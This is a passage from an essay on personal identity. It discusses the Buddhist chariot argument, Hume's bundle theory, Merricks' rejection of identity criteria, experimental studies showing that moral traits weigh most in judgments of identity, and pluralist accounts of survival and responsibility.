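The second claim is doubtful. A pile of chariot parts isn't a chariot, but the same parts correctly assembled seem to be one. A Buddhist can answer that assembling them adds an arrangement, not another object. That is a good answer, but it shows only that a chariot is nothing more than its arranged parts, not that there are no chariots.

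The more modest conclusion also leaves room for responsibility. Later in the dialogue, Nāgasena imagines a thief who says the mangoes he took weren't the ones their owner had planted. The thief is still guilty, because the stolen mangoes grew from the planted ones. Nāgasena thinks a person's later states depend on their earlier ones in a similar way, so people can't escape the results of their actions.

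Parfit once claimed that we could describe reality completely without saying that people exist. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he withdraws this claim but still holds that a person's identity over time consists in physical or psychological continuity.

A bundle also needs a boundary. Ruth's pain and her nurse's boredom occur in the same room, so something other than location has to put them in different bundles. Hume admitted in an appendix to the *Treatise* that he couldn't explain what unites our successive perceptions. His view makes vague boundaries less surprising, but we still need an account of which perceptions go together.

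### Persisting without criteria

In *There Are No Criteria of Identity Over Time*, Merricks (1998) believes that people persist over time but denies that there is any informative rule for when they do. He first distinguishes such rules from evidence. He recognises his daughter at dinner by her face, voice and habits, but these, like Olson's fingerprints, are neither necessary nor sufficient for her to be the same girl.

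Merricks then argues that we don't need a rule to understand her persistence, which consists in her existing at noon and also at dinner. Explaining what a person is doesn't tell us how people persist, either. Even if being a person requires certain mental abilities, that doesn't tell us what would make someone with those abilities the same person tomorrow.

A criterion of personal identity would require two different facts to always go together, such as a girl's continued existence and the continuity of her mind. Merricks thinks we should believe in such a connection only if we have a reason to. Without one, the belief would be no more justified than believing that the Pacific could be larger than the Atlantic only if Columbus sailed to North America.

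Critics worry that without criteria for survival, anyone could turn into a hatbox. Merricks answers that being a person may be essential to us even if there is no complete rule for our survival. His view doesn't make survival mysterious either, because food, oxygen and avoiding moving trains help to explain why someone is still alive.

This offers a different response to the Combined Spectrum. There could be a last operation that Ruth survives, even though no rule about cells and memories explains why it is the last. Parfit thinks this makes sense only if people are separate from their brains and bodies, since he can't see what else the extra fact could consist in. Merricks can answer that the extra fact doesn't have to consist in anything else.

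A problem with rejecting criteria of personal identity is that facts about cells and minds may then never be enough to guarantee that someone has survived. *A Renewed Challenge to Anti-criterialism* (2020) argues that people who reject criteria must accept this and that it has absurd results. One apparent result is that Ruth could fall asleep tonight and somebody else could wake up in her place, with every cell, memory and causal link just as it would have been if she had survived. Langford (2017), in *A Defence of Anti-Criterialism*, argues that earlier attacks of this kind fail. Merricks gives good reason not to assume that a criterion must exist. His case that there isn't one is weaker, because it depends on nobody having a good argument for a particular criterion, and he allows that someone might have one.

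### Where people draw the line

Psychologists have asked which changes make someone seem like a different person. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 people a story about a man named Jim who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Each participant read one of five versions and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

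| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of his conscience took the average past the neutral midpoint of 4. In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 60.7 per cent, personality traits 51.8 and memories 39.2. Among memories, losing cherished ones of time with one's parents scored 53.4 per cent, while losing those of commuting scored 21.7.

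In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) asked 103 people how much they would change if a pill altered particular beliefs, memories or preferences. The average answer was 41.45 per cent for widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, 35.52 for memories, 35.09 for controversial moral beliefs, such as those about abortion, and 27.86 for preferences. The difference between shared moral beliefs and memories was not statistically significant in this study, but it was in a second study of 266 people.

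A third study, with 115 people, suggests why shared beliefs matter more than controversial ones. Participants expected changes in shared beliefs to damage their relationships more, and this expectation statistically accounted for about half of the difference in ratings. Heiphetz and colleagues didn't manipulate these expectations, so the result doesn't prove that the expectations cause the judgments.

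The direction of a moral change can matter too. In Kevin Tobia's study of Phineas, people were more willing to say that he was no longer the same man when he became cruel than when he became kind. Strohminger and Nichols found mixed results. When 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after forty years, they thought becoming cruel would alter the friend's true self by 70.6 per cent and becoming tender-hearted by 58 per cent. But in the pill study, removing psychopathy, presumably an improvement, received the highest average rating of any trait, at 73.6 per cent. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that both good and bad moral changes disrupt judgments of identity more than memory loss does.

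These ratings are poor evidence about numerical identity. A pill that changes someone by 60 per cent doesn't leave 40 per cent of a person numerically the same. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people may think of identity as a matter of degree, but people given a scale from "the same person as before" to "completely different now" could choose points in between whatever they think about identity. Nearly all of Schwenkler and colleagues' participants still counted one Phineas after he became cruel.

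Similarity doesn't fully explain the ratings either. A pure measure of similarity would be the same whether a man changed from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Heiphetz and colleagues cite evidence that people take someone's true self to be morally good. If so, participants may be answering the characterization question, by judging that a man who becomes cruel moves away from who he really is and a man who becomes kind moves towards it.

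Evidence from real illness fits this interpretation. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* quotes Strohminger as saying that someone can change a great deal and "still seem like basically the same person", but damage to their moral faculties can make them unrecognisable. Even then, a daughter who says she no longer recognises her father is still talking about him.

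### Can two theories divide the work?

Pluralists think it is a mistake to use a single relation to settle both survival and responsibility. In one simple version, survival depends on a biological relation and responsibility on a psychological one. On this view, Ruth survived the crash because the organism did, and whether she should answer for the driver's speeding depends on her psychological links with the driver. The view is attractive partly because it allows that a patient in an irreversible vegetative state can still be someone's mother without being answerable for anything she once did.

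But our judgments about survival aren't purely biological. Most people feel that Joe goes with his cerebrum even though the organism he came from stays behind. Our judgments about responsibility aren't purely psychological either. If surgeons copied Ruth's memories of speeding into her sister's brain, we would have no reason to fine her sister. And Ruth's amnesia doesn't seem enough to cancel her own fine.

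Fission makes responsibility even harder to determine. Parfit agrees with David Wiggins that a criminal could hardly escape punishment by dividing in two. He asks whether, if the criminal had been sentenced to twenty years, each of the resulting people should serve twenty years or ten. Their mental links to the criminal may show that both deserve punishment, but not how much.

Treating the two relations as two separate beings also brings back the problem of too many thinkers. If the organism survives and a different, psychological being is responsible, both seem to be thinking in the same place at the same time, and it may be unclear which of them was driving.

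In a more modest form of pluralism, there need be only one person, but different facts about her matter for different purposes, and some purposes require several facts at once. For example, a court that knows Ruth was the driver may also need to know whether she still has the recklessness that made her speed before it decides on a harsher sentence.
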